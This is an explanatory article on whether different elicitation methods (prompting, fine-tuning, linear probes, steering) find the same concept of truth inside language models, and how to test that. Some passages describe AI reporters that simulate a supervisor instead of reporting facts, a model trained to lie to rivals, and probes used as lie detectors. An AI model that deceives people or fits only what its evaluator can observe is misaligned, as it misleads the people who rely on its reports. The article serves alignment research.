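# Whether the Elicitation Method Changes Which Concept a Language Model Tracks

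## The question and the four ways of getting a concept out of a model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Much of what it computes never appears in its output, and some of this internal computation distinguishes between things people have names for, such as French and English, polite and rude requests, or true and false statements. Elicitation means making such a distinction observable. The four common methods are to ask the model a question, train it further on example answers, fit a small classifier to its internal activity, or edit that activity and see how the output changes.

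People tend to give the result the same name whichever method they used. If the subject was truth, they say that the answer, the retrained model, the classifier and the edit all reached "what the model represents as true". Whether all four reach the same concept is an open question. It matters most when another concept agrees with the intended one in most cases. For most statements, what is true matches what a supervisor (the person who writes the labels or grades the answers) would say is true. Anyone who hopes to use a model to check things that no person can check needs a method that reaches truth itself.

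### Hidden states, directions and latent concepts

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a token's list and the lists of earlier tokens, and adds the result to that token's list. The list after layer 20 is therefore the original list plus everything the first twenty layers added. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying and changing the insides of language models, describes this running sum as the main channel along which information travels. A token's list after a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation. Because later tokens draw on earlier ones, the hidden state at the end of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence, so researchers often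 read that one.

These lists are long. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on a family of models, gives 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer for the version with 8 billion parameters, and 126 layers and 16,384 numbers for the version with 405 billion. A ten-token sentence therefore produces about 1.3 million unlabeled numbers in the smaller model.

A single number in the list usually doesn't stand for a single concept. Zhang and colleagues explain that networks represent more features than they have individual units by giving each feature its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others. A direction is a line in the space of hidden states, written as another list of 4,096 numbers. Reading a hidden state along it means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the totals are high for true statements and low for false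 ones, the line is a truth direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that many concepts work this way. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) adds evidence for the hypothesis, which remains unproven and doesn't claim to cover every concept.

A latent concept is a distinction that a model represents internally, whether or not its output shows it. For example, in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built a model that gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the training data, so the model must have inferred it. The researchers recovered the word both by clever questioning and by inspecting the model's internal activity.

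### What goes in and what comes out

In prompting, the researcher writes "Is the following statement true?", adds the statement, and records either the model's answer or the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". Prompting does not change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes.

Fine-tuning takes in example inputs together with the outputs the trainer wants, and gives back a changed model. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples, and the researcher then puts new questions to the result. (Public chat assistants have already been through a large dose of this, known as post-training, so a prompt to an assistant is never a prompt to an untouched text predictor.)

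In probing, the researcher runs a set of statements through the model, records the hidden state for each at some layer, and labels each statement true or false. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the hidden states. The probe is usually linear, so it consists of a direction and a cut-off. Probing does not use the model's own answers. Zhang and colleagues give the standard warning that a good score shows that a concept can be decoded from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it.

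In steering, a researcher alters a model's text by adding a steering vector $v$ to the hidden state $h$ during a run. Later layers then receive $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ sets the direction of the change and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Researchers usually compute $v$ as a mean difference, which is the average hidden state over prompts that bring out a behaviour minus the average over prompts that bring out its opposite. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists refusal, personality, factuality and uncertainty among the things that researchers have controlled with methods of this family.

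One method can succeed where another fails. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring the ability out by other means. On multiple-choice questions, prompting worked and steering failed. This result is about abilities rather than concepts, and an outright failure is much easier to notice than a case where two methods both seem to work but have found different things.

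### The tampered camera

The best-known version of the contrast between truth and a supervisor's opinion comes from the Alignment Research Center, which works on aligning AI systems with human intentions. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will record next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions whose footage they will like. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage.

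Suppose one sequence ends with the diamond gone and the camera showing a fake picture of it. The predicted footage looks fine and doesn't reveal the tampering. But the predictor could hardly have forecast that footage without representing the tampering somewhere internally, since the tampering is why the picture still shows a diamond.

Christiano and colleagues propose to extract this information with a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Trainers would fit the reporter on simple scenes in which people are sure of what happened, and hope that it still works in scenes where they are not. This training could produce two very different reporters. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents about the room into human terms. A human simulator uses only the footage and the actions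 to work out what a person would conclude. Both answer yes when the diamond is in the room and the camera shows it. If the diamond is gone but a hacked camera still shows it, the simulator answers yes and the translator answers no.

The simulator is a different calculation that uses different inputs and happens to give the same answers on easy scenes. It need not have any motive to please or deceive.

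There is a decent case for expecting the translator, because the predictor already represents what is going on and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. An earlier post on the same problem, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, reports that many of the optimists among machine-learning researchers expect something like this, but it also gives two reasons for doubt. First, labels may contain predictable errors, which reward a reporter that predicts the labeller. Second, a system that already predicts people can reuse that machinery to answer as they would, whereas translating its internal state into words may need new machinery. The second reason seems a particular problem for language models, which learn from human writing. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the contrast directly to language models and hypothesizes that a model can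 have internal features that track the facts while its outputs fit whatever the evaluator can observe.

The Alignment Research Center invited solutions in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals. One family would reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is real or the camera is hacked. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a random seed to pick a story that fits the footage, so its answers vary with that state but are meaningless. These are deliberately worst-case arguments, so one conceivable failure is enough to reject a proposal. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training usually produces a simulator.

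### A thousand statements

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 statements as true or false and gets 950 right, and the 50 mistakes follow a pattern, such as all being popular misconceptions. Suppose also that the model correctly represents both the truth of all 1,000 statements and the supervisor's opinion of them. A reporter of the truth would match 950 of the supervisor's labels, while a reporter of the supervisor's opinion would match all 1,000. Training that rewards agreement with the labels therefore favours the second reporter, and only because of the 50 statements it gets wrong.

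The gap between the two reporters' scores depends on the supervisor's mistakes being predictable. If all 50 mistakes were unpredictable slips, the best guess at the supervisor's label would always be the truth, and both reporters would score 950. With 30 misconceptions and 20 slips, the scores would be 950 and 980. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result in a formal model of training: if the evaluator's mistakes are learnable, every system that performs optimally under that evaluator's feedback, in training and beyond it, simulates the evaluator.

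The obvious fix is to discard the 50 and use only the 950 statements that the supervisor got right. Both reporters now match every label, so something else about the method has to determine which one training produces. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, even with perfect feedback throughout training, a procedure that is indifferent between equally capable systems may produce the simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data. The theorem gives no probability for this outcome, and it does not apply to a procedure that favours the honest system for some other reason.

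The 50 discarded statements are conflict cases, examples on which truth and the supervisor's opinion differ. They favour opinion when labelled by the supervisor but would favour truth if labelled correctly. A supervisor doesn't have correct labels for conflict cases, at least on the questions where the method would be useful.

A probe reads the model's hidden state instead of its answers, but it has the same problem if its labels come from the same 950 statements. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the first encoding truth and the second encoding the supervisor's opinion. Among the 950, true statements sit around (1, 3) and false ones around (−1, −3), so either number separates them. The mean difference is (2, 6). A true statement that the supervisor believes to be false would sit at (1, −3). Its score along the mean difference is 2 × 1 + 6 × (−3) = −16, so the probe classifies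 it as false, matching the supervisor's opinion rather than the truth.

A logistic-regression probe, a very common kind, also takes account of how much each number varies within a class. Suppose the two numbers are independent and normally distributed within each class, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1. Given plenty of data, the probe in effect divides each entry of the mean difference by that number's variance, which gives (2/0.04, 6/1), or (50, 6). The conflict case now scores 50 − 18 = +32, which means "true". Both directions come from the same hidden states and labels, and both sort the 950 almost without error, but they classify the conflict case differently.

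Something similar happens in real models. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave models a secret bit, 0 or 1, in a game that called for reporting it truthfully to an ally and reversing it for a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always identical, so a probe fitted on those trials alone can't distinguish them. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. One model, Gemma-2-9B, had learned through rewards to lie on every rival trial. On those trials, the ally-fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) This is an almost perfect ranking in reverse, equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label, reached 1.000 on the same hidden states.

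So the true bit was still readable. However, the comparison is weakened by the second probe having about twice as many examples, and by the prompt stating the bit outright, which means the probe may be reading a retained copy of the input rather than a belief. Another comparison from the same work is closer to the 950 statements. Jayabahu fitted two probes to Llama-3.1-8B, each on ally trials only, under two different wordings of the instructions. Under one wording, both probes were perfect on new ally trials. On the same rival trials, one scored 0.080 for the true bit and the other scored 0.986.

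When the labels don't determine which concept a method finds, other factors do, and they differ by method. A probe's result can depend on the layer, the type of classifier or, as with Llama, the wording around the statements. Fine-tuning finds whichever concept the training process reaches most easily from the starting model. A steering vector includes everything that differs between its two sets of prompts, intended or not. Methods that work without labels depend on salience, meaning how prominent a feature is in the hidden states. A prompt may elicit the answer the user appears to want (sycophancy). Christiano and colleagues recognized that looking inside a model would not by itself remove the problem, because someone searching a network for the unit that represents the diamond might find the one that represents "human thinks there is a diamond".

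### What the answer could be

The four methods might all reach one concept and differ only in how noisily they measure it. That would be consistent with the finding in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that truth probes generalise reasonably well from limited supervision. The methods might instead reach several nearby concepts, which is one way to read the finding by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) that truth directions change with the layer, the task and the instructions. A model might also have both general and specific versions of a concept. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes this for truth, with some directions that work in every domain tested and others that work mainly in one. Or the usual evidence might be unable to settle the question, because geometrically different vectors can produce the same behaviour,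 as *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports for steering.

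## How to test whether two methods found the same concept

A prompt and a probe may both sort statements into true and false. To test whether they use the same concept, a researcher can compare their answers, compare the directions behind those answers, or remove or replace what each method found and see what the model then does. The tests below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest evidence. Conflict cases still need to be checked when using the stronger tests, because most of those tests can mislead if the data contain no such cases.

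### Agreement on conflict cases

The easiest test is to run both methods on the same statements and count how often they agree, but the overall count can't distinguish two concepts from one concept measured with some noise. Of the 1,000 statements in the previous section, truth and the supervisor's opinion differ on 50. If one method tracks truth perfectly and the other tracks opinion perfectly, they agree on 950. If both track truth but each makes independent random mistakes on 2.5% of statements, they agree on about 951. On the 50 conflict cases, the expected agreement is 0 in the first situation and about 48 in the second, so even ten conflict cases would be enough to tell the two situations apart.

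Ordinary data contain few cases where the two concepts give different answers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports an experiment in which Llama-3.3-70B answered multiple-choice science questions, then answered them again with a note from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. The model switched to the expert's answer 8.5% of the time, so a method that reads its original view and one that reads its stated answer would agree about nine times in ten.

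Researchers usually have to construct conflict cases. In the same work, true and false statements followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement was the one that went against the user's expectation. This separates truth from expectation, but it puts the model in an odd context, which could by itself make a probe fail. Agreement on conflict cases also rules out only the rival concept those cases were built to exclude. For example, two methods that both classify popular misconceptions as false might still differ on errors found in encyclopedias.

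### Transfer to new data

A transfer test trains a probe on statements about one subject, such as geography, and tests it on statements about another, such as arithmetic. Success shows that the probe can separate true from false statements in both subjects. But a probe that tracks the supervisor's opinion instead of truth would transfer just as well if the supervisor was right about both.

Failed transfer is easier to misinterpret because it can mean either that no shared direction exists or that the first probe didn't find it. In the previous section's two-number example, a mean-difference probe trained on ordinary statements got the conflict cases backwards, even though the first number encodes truth in both sets. Training on equal amounts of both averages out the second number, which encodes opinion, so the mean difference becomes (2, 0) and sorts everything correctly. The truthfulness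 spectrum experiments found the same pattern in real models. Some probes transferred badly, but joint training gave a probe that worked on every kind of data.

Joint training can also mislead in the opposite way, by making two separate features look like one. Suppose the first number encodes truth for geography and stays at zero for arithmetic, and the second does the opposite. A probe with the direction (1, 1) separates true from false statements in both subjects because it adds the two features together. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* raises this as a possible explanation of its own general directions.

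### The angle between directions

When both methods yield a direction, the obvious comparison is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top w_B}{\|w_A\|\,\|w_B\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance, but the directions are still far from identical.

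Plain cosine gives every dimension equal weight, but hidden states vary a great deal along some dimensions and hardly at all along others. In the truthfulness spectrum data, fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192 carried most of the variation. Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this by weighting each dimension by how much the data vary along it:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

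Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. If they vary independently, multiplying by $\Sigma$ scales each entry by that dimension's variance.

Consider two independent dimensions with variances 100 and 0.01, and the directions (1, 5) and (1, −5):

$$\cos = \frac{1 - 25}{26} \approx -0.92 \qquad \cos_\Sigma = \frac{100 - 0.25}{100 + 0.25} \approx 0.995$$

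By plain cosine, the directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) are nearly opposite. But if the first number in a hidden state typically lies about 10 from its average and the second only about 0.1, the second has little effect on a probe's score along either direction. With averages of zero, a typical hidden state of (10, 0.1) scores 10.5 along one direction and 9.5 along the other. If the data are normally distributed and each probe has its cut-off at the average, the probes disagree on only about 3% of hidden states. The same directions would have very different effects as steering vectors. Adding (1, 5) raises the second number by 5, fifty times its usual variation, and adding (1, −5) lowers it by the same amount.

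Across pairs of datasets in the truthfulness spectrum experiments, Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56% for plain cosine. Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which helps explain the high figure. Like overall agreement, it can miss disagreements on kinds of cases that the dataset lacks. The mean-difference and logistic probes from the previous section had the directions (2, 6) and (50, 6). Their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.97 on statements where truth and opinion agree, but −0.81 on conflict cases with the same spread. Their plain cosine is 0.43 whatever the data. A Mahalanobis cosine therefore means little unless the researcher also reports which data were used to compute $\Sigma$.

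### Similarity of whole representations

Neither fine-tuning nor prompting supplies a direction to compare, and two models may not even use the same axes. Neuroscientists had a similar problem in matching brain recordings to computer models, where no unit on one side corresponds to a unit on the other. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed comparing distances instead. For $N$ statements, the researcher measures the distance between every pair of hidden states in each system, then correlates the two lists of distances:

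$$\mathrm{RSA}(X, Y) = \rho_s(d_X, d_Y)$$

For $N$ statements, each list has $N(N-1)/2$ distances, so 100 statements give 4,950. The correlation $\rho_s$ is usually Spearman's, which uses only the order of the distances.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare neural networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two sets of hidden states, with one row per statement and every column shifted to average zero. The linear version is

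$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It amounts to multiplying every pair of hidden states together within each system, and then taking the cosine between the two resulting tables. Rotating either set of hidden states, or scaling all of it by one factor, leaves CKA unchanged.

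These scores suit broad questions about whether two networks organise their inputs alike, but they can miss a difference in a single concept because the components with the most variation dominate them. In synthetic data for *Geometric Stability* (2026), deleting only the largest component cut CKA from 1 to 0.27. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) instead deleted components from the smallest up, using the last layer of BERT, an older language model. They had to remove 97% of the components before CKA showed a larger difference than it shows between two BERTs trained from different random starts. By then, the accuracy of a sentiment probe had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Truth seems to be another concept these scores can miss, since the truthfulness spectrum researchers found true and false statements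 intermixed along the components with the most variation.

Both scores can also miss the effect of steering. Adding the same vector to every hidden state doesn't change the distances between them, and CKA subtracts the average, so both scores stay at exactly 1 at the layer where the vector is added. But Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, found that such a constant shift can change a model's behaviour substantially.

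The result of a comparison also depends on the inputs chosen. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared how closely different speech representations match the known acoustic arrangement of vowels. Pre-trained models beat simple spectral features by 0.0545. Changing which vowels were compared, while keeping their number fixed, moved that gap by 0.146 on average. Similarly, a score for truth computed over easy statements may not hold for contested ones.

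A high score, even on well-chosen inputs, doesn't show how a network uses its representation, so a researcher has to intervene on the network to find out. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and pushed the units in some of them to specialise in single digits. The average CKA with ordinary networks was 0.976 whether or not the units had specialised, but the specialised networks did worse on heavily blurred images (28% correct against 32%).

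### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure edits hidden states so that a classifier can no longer detect a chosen concept in them, while changing as little else as possible. To compare two methods, a researcher erases what one found and checks whether the other still works, then repeats the test in reverse. If a truth probe still works after opinion is erased, and an opinion probe still works after truth is erased, the two probes don't depend on the same single direction.

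Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average hidden state. Their formula makes the averages equal with the smallest possible edit:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

The erasure formula first subtracts the overall average $\mu$ from the hidden state $x$. $W$ rescales the result so that the data vary equally in every direction, $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with the concept's labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the resulting vector from $x$ leaves a hidden state with no linear trace of the concept.

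Correlated concepts complicate this test. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when two labels are associated, linearly erasing one across the whole dataset either destroys the linear signal for the other or leaves the erased concept readable among examples that share the other label.

The thousand statements show how this can mislead. Suppose half are true, and the 50 conflict cases divide evenly between truths the supervisor rejects and falsehoods the supervisor accepts. Erasing truth from the two-number hidden states leaves a single number, equal to the second minus 2.7 times the first. It averages zero for both true and false statements, so the erasure worked as defined. But among statements the supervisor accepts, the true ones average 0.3 and the false ones 5.7, so truth is easy to read within that group. With the same spreads as before, the AUROC for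 opinion drops from almost 1 to about 0.68. Someone who saw only this drop might wrongly conclude that truth and opinion were one concept.

He et al. propose a remedy, tested on images, that makes the averages for true and false statements equal within each group separately. Among accepted statements, the averages are (1, 3) for true and (−1, 3) for false, so erasing the difference removes the first number and leaves opinion intact. This again requires conflict cases, because without them the accepted group contains no false statements to compare.

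*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) points out that nonlinear classifiers can often recover a concept after linear erasure. A model's later layers are also nonlinear, so if its behavior doesn't change after erasure, it may still be using information the probe can no longer detect. Stronger erasure is possible, but Avitan and Goldberg (2026) warn in *MANCE* that removing a concept risks damaging others that correlate with it, which would make the test's result hard to interpret.

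### Swapping hidden states

An interchange intervention replaces part of one run's hidden state with the same part from another run. The researcher runs the model on a base input and a source input, copies across only the part thought to carry the concept, and lets the later layers continue. For a concept along one direction $u$ of length 1, the edited state is

$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{base}} + \left(u^\top h_{\text{source}} - u^\top h_{\text{base}}\right) u$$

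The swap leaves everything perpendicular to $u$ unchanged. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extended the idea from individual units to subspaces, and researchers now often train a rotation to find the subspace where swaps work best. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the model gives the output the hypothesis predicts.

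Swapping can support a stronger conclusion than erasure because it tests a specific prediction. Suppose the base is a true statement that the supervisor accepts, and the source is a popular misconception that the supervisor also accepts. In the two-number model, swapping truth alone turns (1, 3) into (−1, 3). The model's answer to "is this true?" should change, while its answer to "would the supervisor agree?" should stay the same. If swaps along the prompt's direction and the probe's direction both have this effect, and also change the later hidden states in the same way, that is strong evidence that the two methods found the same concept. Matching answers alone would be weaker evidence, since different steering vectors can produce the same behaviour.

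The edited state may be one the model would never produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with hidden states that fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of a state at $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of one at $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc. They found that three common kinds of intervention produce states outside the model's normal range. Many of these shifts are harmless, but in constructed examples they activated pathways that are inactive in normal use and still produced the predicted output. The swap therefore seemed to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't ordinarily use.

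The search for the right subspace can also be too flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map from hidden states to concepts can be any nonlinear function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can fit any algorithm. They reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence when the map is linear and the same search fails on an untrained copy of the model.

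## Trained probes and the number of truth directions

Researchers have trained truth probes on statements about cities, sums, novels and ethics, and on models' own answers to exam questions, and the resulting directions often differ. They could all be rough estimates of one truth direction, or a model could have several. If it has several, the result of comparing probes with prompts or steering would depend on which probe the researcher chose.

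### How a probe gets its direction

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used a typical procedure to rebuild an early truth probe. They started with several thousand short statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies, each labeled 1 for true or 0 for false. They ran every statement through LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, and kept the hidden state of the last word at a late layer, since only the end of a sentence can reflect all of it. They then trained the probe on the hidden states and labels, without the text.

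Their probe was a small neural network. A linear probe does the same job with a single direction $\theta$, which researchers usually compute in one of two ways. The mean difference subtracts one average hidden state from the other:

$$\theta_{\text{mean}} = \bar h_{\text{true}} - \bar h_{\text{false}}$$

Logistic regression looks for the direction that makes the labels most probable:

$$\theta_{\text{log}} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i \left[\, y_i \log \sigma(\theta^\top h_i) + (1-y_i)\log\left(1-\sigma(\theta^\top h_i)\right) \right]$$

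Here $h_i$ is the hidden state for statement $i$, $y_i$ is its label, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a score into a probability. Training adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to raise the sum. Researchers usually add a penalty on large entries in $\theta$, called regularization, to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training set.

Both formulas use only hidden states and labels, so any feature that tends to be higher for statements labelled 1 can enter the direction, whether or not it relates to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would have scored well on their data, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "believed by person X". Ruling these out requires statements for which truth and the property differ, and people often can't label such statements with confidence.

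A probe trained to detect truth might also be tracking the probability of the text. "The city of Paris is in France" is both true and what a language model would predict. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the truth of statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave them. Adding "not" to the statements changed the correlation to −0.63, because the model still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in".

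### One direction across subjects

Marks and Tegmark wrote simple, uncontroversial statements from fixed templates, trained probes on some templates and tested them on others. In the LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the most striking transfer was from number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") to statements about what Spanish words mean. Probes trained only on the comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements, although the two kinds of statement share no obvious superficial feature.

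They also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely endings of text that made no factual claim. Those probes did well on the Spanish words, where truth and probability almost coincide, but worse than chance on some sets where the two conflict. So the models linearly represent something about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

Marks and Tegmark then added probe directions to the hidden states of false statements to see whether the model would label them true. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (as confident as for real truths). With probes trained on statements about cities, the mean difference scored 0.77 in the 13-billion model and logistic regression only 0.13. In the 70-billion model they scored 0.58 and 0.55. But a mean-difference probe trained on the nonfactual text scored 0.70 and 0.68 in the two models. The test used the Spanish words, so it can't show that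 the models were responding to truth rather than probability.

They also acknowledge that uncontroversial statements can't separate what is true from what is commonly believed. Their evidence for a shared direction is good, but it doesn't show whether that direction would track the truth or the supervisor's judgment when the two differ.

### The negation problem

Levinstein and Herrmann made probes fail with a much simpler change, negating the test statements. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six subjects and tested them on a seventh, scientific facts. Accuracy was 81% to 83%, depending on the layer. On negated versions of the scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than chance. Adding the original affirmative facts and negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated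 scientific facts only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that matches truth only in data like the training set.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a structure that explains the failure. They modelled the hidden state of statement $j$ in topic $i$ as

$$\hat a_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P$$

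where $\mu_i$ is the topic's average, $\tau_{ij}$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p_i$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction $t_G$ is a general truth direction, pointing from false to true in both cases. The other, $t_P$, reverses its meaning with polarity (whether the statement is affirmative or negated). Moving along it takes affirmative statements towards truth and negated ones towards falsehood.

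For affirmative statements, the mean difference is then $2(t_G + t_P)$, and for negated ones it is $2(t_G - t_P)$. Whether a probe fitted to the first works on the second depends on the sign of

$$(t_G + t_P)^\top (t_G - t_P) = \|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2$$

If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the probe labels true negations as false and false ones as true. If they have the same length, the probe can't separate true negations from false ones, and if $t_G$ is longer, the probe transfers to negations. Averaging the mean differences for affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$, so training on equal numbers of each should fix the problem.

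The formula also fits what Marks and Tegmark had seen in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions became perpendicular in later layers and finally lined up, as they would if $t_G$ started out shorter than $t_P$ and became longer.

Bürger and colleagues tested their account mainly on LLaMA-3-8B. Their classifier, built around $t_G$, reached 94% accuracy on topics missing from its training data, about the same as logistic regression trained on the same mixture. It did better than logistic regression on statements joined by "and" or "or" (75% against 70%) and on clear-cut replies in role-play scenarios (95% against 79%). Half of these scenarios gave the model a reason to lie, such as selling a house with hidden termites. With both $t_G$ and $t_P$ removed, a new probe could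 still separate true from false statements about cities, which suggests that some features track truth only within a topic.

More capable models seem to have less trouble with negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports training probes on affirmative statements about six topics and testing them on the negations. The probes failed to transfer on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers argue that the earlier failures were due more to the models than to the probes. To check that the probes weren't creating the structure themselves, they also tested four types of probe on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

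"Succeeded" here means only that the AUROC was above 0.5. By the formula above, a mean-difference probe succeeds if $t_G$ is even slightly longer than $t_P$. The failures in Llama-2-7B therefore don't show that it lacks a general truth direction, since one could exist but be shorter than the polarity-sensitive direction.

### Different tasks, different directions

Negation leaves the subject of a statement alone. When the task itself changes, the case for a single direction gets weaker.

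Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, had models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading passages, biology and arithmetic. They trained logistic-regression probes on a hidden state from the end of each answer to predict whether the answer was correct. The probes mostly transferred poorly between datasets. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with a higher similarity tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). The only pair above 0.7 came from two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and those probes worked on each other's data.

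Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, with a penalty that pushes most entries of the direction to exactly zero. The sparse probes were about as accurate, and most pairs shared less than 15% of their nonzero entries. They then tried to rebuild each dataset's direction as a weighted sum of the other six. The best sum did worse than a probe trained on the dataset itself, so each direction seems to have a part that the others don't provide.

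*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports even larger angles between correctness directions for science questions, biology questions and questions about popular misconceptions in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. No pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most cosines were within 0.17 of zero.

Angles alone don't establish separate concepts, though. As the previous section explained, plain cosine gives full weight to dimensions along which hidden states barely vary, so it can be misleading. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs between which probes transferred well, and a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The failed transfers that Azizian and colleagues observed are better evidence of separate concepts than the angles are.

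Those probes also had a different target, which was whether a model had just answered correctly. Marks and Tegmark deliberately exclude this from their definition of truth. A probe can predict correct answers partly from how hard the question is, and a model may represent difficulty in biology very differently from difficulty in arithmetic. The probes' directions could then differ a good deal even if the model has a single truth direction for plain statements.

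Training on more varied data helps probes generalize, but only partly. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored 82% on new questions from that set but averaged 54% elsewhere. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy to about 70% on kinds of task the probe hadn't seen, such as summarization, and ten examples per dataset were enough. Variety therefore mattered far more than volume, as one would expect if single-dataset probes go wrong by picking up quirks of their dataset. Still, 70% is far from what a universal truth detector would score, since guessing would give 50%.

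### Typos, word order and translation

A probe that fails on new data may have the wrong direction, or the new hidden states may contain less information about truth. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by training a new probe for each kind of altered statement. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated statements into French and Spanish. If a probe trained and tested on misspelled statements does badly, a mismatch between training and test data can't be the reason.

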